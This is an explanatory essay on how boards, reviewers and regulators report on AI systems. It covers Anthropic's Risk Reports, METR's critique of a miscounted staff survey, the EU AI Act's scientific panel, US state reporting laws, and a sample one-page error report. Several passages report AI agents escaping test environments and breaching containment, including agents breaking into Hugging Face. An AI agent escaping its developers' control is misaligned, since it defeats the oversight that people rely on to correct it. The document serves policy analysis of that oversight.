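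A full validation would require reading 1,140 entries. That would take the board nearly four quarters, so the company would have to pay for more readers. Repeating it after every small update would be impractical. The charter could allow minor changes once the system passes the secret questions, but the board should decide which changes are minor.

A single dangerous error shouldn't trigger a full validation, since an encyclopedia with a million entries will almost certainly contain dangerous errors. If an expert finds a dose that confuses milligrams with micrograms, the company should correct it the same day and search every other entry for the same mistake. If there are many more, the board has good reason to start a full validation without waiting for the next quarterly sample.

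## What do regular reports tell a board and the public?

Who writes a regular report largely determines what readers can learn from it. A company that reports on itself chooses the evidence, while an outside reviewer can disagree with the company but may see only part of what it knows. Several laws now require AI companies to report on their models, but these laws are about disasters that large models might cause. None would make the company behind the example encyclopedia publish an error rate, so its board would have to do that.

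### Who writes the report

A company's report on itself is a good record of what the company claims. Readers can compare it with the previous report and with later events, and they can hold the company to any promises in it. They usually can't check the evidence behind the claims, because the company holds most of it.

The company may not know everything either. AI companies have to report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and in 2026 they reported several in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November that these reports hadn't given her officials an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some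 cases from the press.

An outside reviewer sees more of the evidence than readers do, and the report shows whether the reviewer agrees with the company. Readers still have to trust the reviewer about anything that isn't public, so they need to know what the reviewer saw and whether the company could have blocked publication.

A follow-up report covers what a company did about earlier promises or advice. Meta's reports on its Oversight Board's recommendations are an example. This is often the easiest kind of report to verify. If the encyclopedia's makers claim that every entry now shows the date of its last check, anyone can open a few entries and look.

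Companies seem to put less effort into follow-up than into new assessments. Anthropic has promised to grade its own progress towards its public safety goals. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, is more than 90 pages long, but the section reviewing progress and past decisions takes up less than a page. The contents list puts the start of that section on the same page as the start of the appendices. A first report has little to look back on, so later ones will be a fairer test.

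### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports as part of a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the reports assess the overall risk from the company's models and explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company publishes the reports with some redactions.

The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse and revised its past rating of that risk for the worse. This counts in favour of the reports, since a company that only wanted publicity could have left the gap out. But nobody could have found the gap by reading the February report closely, because Anthropic didn't know about it when it wrote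 that report.

Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds between the reports. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better test, but a reader who compared only the verdicts in the two reports would miss that the threshold had changed.

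The August report was also slightly out of date when it appeared, since it covers events only up to 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report but hadn't requested one for this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thinks the Trust should at least request a review next time.

### What an outside review added

METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey in its review of one section of the February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show the model's limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which 16 employees answered. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

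Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company got that result.

1. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. Somebody who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as somebody who thought it was zero.
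2. Five of the 16 chose a different answer at first.
3. Anthropic contacted people whose answers implied a higher risk and asked them to clarify, but didn't do the same with people whose answers implied a low one.
4. After these conversations, Anthropic counted all five as negative, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

An accurate summary would have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary, and published two reviews, one of the original text and one that assumed the correction.

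METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had tested the model itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed. Explaining this is more useful than simply approving the conclusion, because readers learn that the conclusion was probably right and that the survey was a poor reason to believe it.

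METR also described the limits of its review. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it couldn't check. It also lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to closely examine Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous fields. It didn't review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, or judge whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private.

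Under its nondisclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and, because the arrangement was a pilot, block publication entirely. It did neither. METR disclosed this veto power and wants future agreements to allow only redactions. The veto was less dangerous because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

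METR finished the final draft of its review seven weeks after first seeing the private material, and published it in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the section nor the review applied to it. A board that reviews a fast-changing system will often have the same problem, which is a good reason to put the version number at the top of its report.

### The EU's scientific panel

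EU law gives outside experts a role in following up on what companies report. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules with advice from a scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

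Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission. The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the UN panel's and exclude anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest.

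The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. That class is for the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU.

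The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

1. Members may start to prepare an alert whenever they like, without waiting for a request.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 of the 60, must vote for it.
3. The panel sends the alert, with the facts and its reasons, through a secure channel.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can then demand information from the company, evaluate the model or ask for changes, or it can close the alert and do nothing.

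The procedure doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert. The regulation's list of what must be public includes the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets or other protected information, but doesn't mention alerts by name. The panel could therefore raise an alert that the public never hears about. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so an alert they prepare on their own initiative appears to be unpaid.

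The panel can't make a company hand over documents. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, has to ask the AI Office, with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office weighs this against the company's trade secrets and may refuse, but it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can put the request to the company.

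Even then, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see the reply, and only for a limited time. This fits badly with the voting rule, because if those three members found something alarming in a company's documents, they would need at least 28 votes from colleagues who weren't allowed to read them.

The panel also can't fine a company or order it to test or change a model. The Commission can do both, with fines of up to 3% of the company's yearly sales.

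Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission was planning to rely on the panel's alerts until its own full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission appointed nobody to the panel until June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten months of the year before those powers began.

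The panel has since been more useful. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This was a sensible use of outside experts, because officials had a series of separate incident reports and the panel helped them ask for a complete list.

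That second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first that members could attend in person. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects it wanted scientific advice on, and members could propose others. In the afternoon, the members defined the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still planning most of its work.

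It is unclear what the companies' answers will lead to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies within weeks. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

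### What the reporting laws cover

Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A signatory gives the AI Office a risk report on each model with systemic risk around the time of release, and updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The public gets at most a summary of these reports. After a serious incident, the company has two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

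California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, meaning one trained with an enormous amount of computing, and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives readers some protection that a voluntary report doesn't, although enforcement depends on somebody discovering the falsehood.

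New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The audits could catch mistakes like the miscounted survey, provided the auditors see the original answers and not just the company's summary.

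These rules all cover severe risks from large models. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. An encyclopedia entry that gives the wrong dose would not qualify, even if the mistake eventually harms more than 50 patients.

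The EU's rules come closer, because a death caused by a model can count as a serious incident. But someone would first have to trace the death to the model, and the report would cover only that event, not how many other entries were wrong. The duties also fall on the model's developer, so if the encyclopedia's makers rent their model, most of these rules would apply to their supplier.

### Do mandatory reports work?

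New York City offers the best evidence on what happens when a law makes companies publish audits of their algorithms. Under Local Law 144, employers who use certain software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of compliance in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, much as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

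The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such software, has decided that its software doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

New York City was also missing possible violations of its law on hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer protection department enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in the law's first two years, probably because rejected candidates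 seldom know that software played a part. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

The evidence covers whether employers published audits, and can't show whether those audits were accurate or made hiring fairer. The hiring law also applies to thousands of employers, while the laws on frontier models apply to a handful of well-known companies, so a missing report would be much easier to notice. The Comptroller's findings are more worrying for the frontier-model laws, because a regulator that doesn't read reports closely can miss problems even when few companies file them.

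New York would have avoided much of the confusion if it had required every large employer to file a document, even one stating only that it used no such software. A missing document would then have been a clear breach. The encyclopedia's board can apply the same rule to itself by publishing a report on a fixed date each quarter, even when it has found nothing.

### A one-page report for the example encyclopedia

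Some researchers have designed fuller reports than a small board could manage. The third-party assurance framework by Kim and colleagues includes a report template based on business accounting, with recommendations for improving the system. They tried the framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool, and found early signs that it was useful, though they think it needs larger and longer tests.

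The encyclopedia's board has 150 hours a quarter and its readers are busy doctors, so a one-page report is more realistic. The figures below are invented, for a board that follows the monitoring plan and samples 200 random entries.

| Line | What the board might write | What the line prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version reviewed | Release 7, as readers saw it on 1 April. We did not test the chat assistant. | The company applying the result to a later version or another product |
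| Sample and method | A statistician outside the company drew 200 entries at random. We chose 40 more because of complaints or other warning signs. One expert read each entry for half an hour, and a second expert confirmed every error. | Readers mistaking hand-picked entries for typical ones |
| Errors found | 5 faulty entries among the 200 random ones and 6 among the other 40. Over the past year we caught 32 of 80 planted errors. | Anyone combining the two samples into one misleading rate |
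| Errors estimated | About 6% of all entries are faulty, or roughly 60,000. If we catch 40% of errors, the plausible range is 3% to 14%. | Readers taking the errors found for all the errors there are |
| Changes since the last report | Random sample: 4 faulty entries last time, 5 now. Secret questions: 22 wrong last time, 24 now. Neither change is significant. The company dropped two publishers from its sources. One board member left. | A slow decline going unnoticed, or a change in the board looking like a change in the encyclopedia |
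| Access refused | We asked for the search logs behind 12 entries. The company refused, citing its contract with a supplier. | Readers assuming that the board saw everything it wanted |
| Advice not followed | In January we advised the company to show on each entry when somebody last checked it. It declined because of the cost. | The company dropping advice without anyone noticing |

The company will probably object most to the estimate, because the experts found faults in only 2.5% of the random entries. The board can print the correction for missed errors in a footnote (2.5% ÷ 0.40 = 6.25%). The share found and the estimate should always appear together. If a company quotes only the 2.5%, it leaves out the errors that the experts missed. The true rate could also be as low as 3%, so a critic shouldn't quote only the 14%.

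Every line should appear in every report. If the company refused nothing, the board should write "none". Otherwise, a reader can't tell a quarter with full access from one in which the board forgot to mention a refusal or agreed to keep quiet about it. Rejected advice should stay in the report, with its original date, until the company acts on it or the board changes its mind. If the list gets long, the board can drop its less important suggestions. The report doesn't need to list advice the company followed, because the company has every reason to announce that itself.

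The line about changes should also include any change in what counts as an error. If the board decided in July to stop counting outdated citations, the number of faulty entries might fall without any improvement in the encyclopedia. The report should then give the number under both definitions for at least one quarter.

The board should publish the report itself. The company could see a draft a week before publication to correct factual mistakes and request redactions of information the charter already lists as confidential. The report should mark each redaction, and the company shouldn't have a veto.

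The board can hold back the details of a dangerous error until the company has corrected the entry. But it should eventually publish every error, because a doctor who relied on an entry in March needs to know that it was wrong, even if the company corrected it in April.
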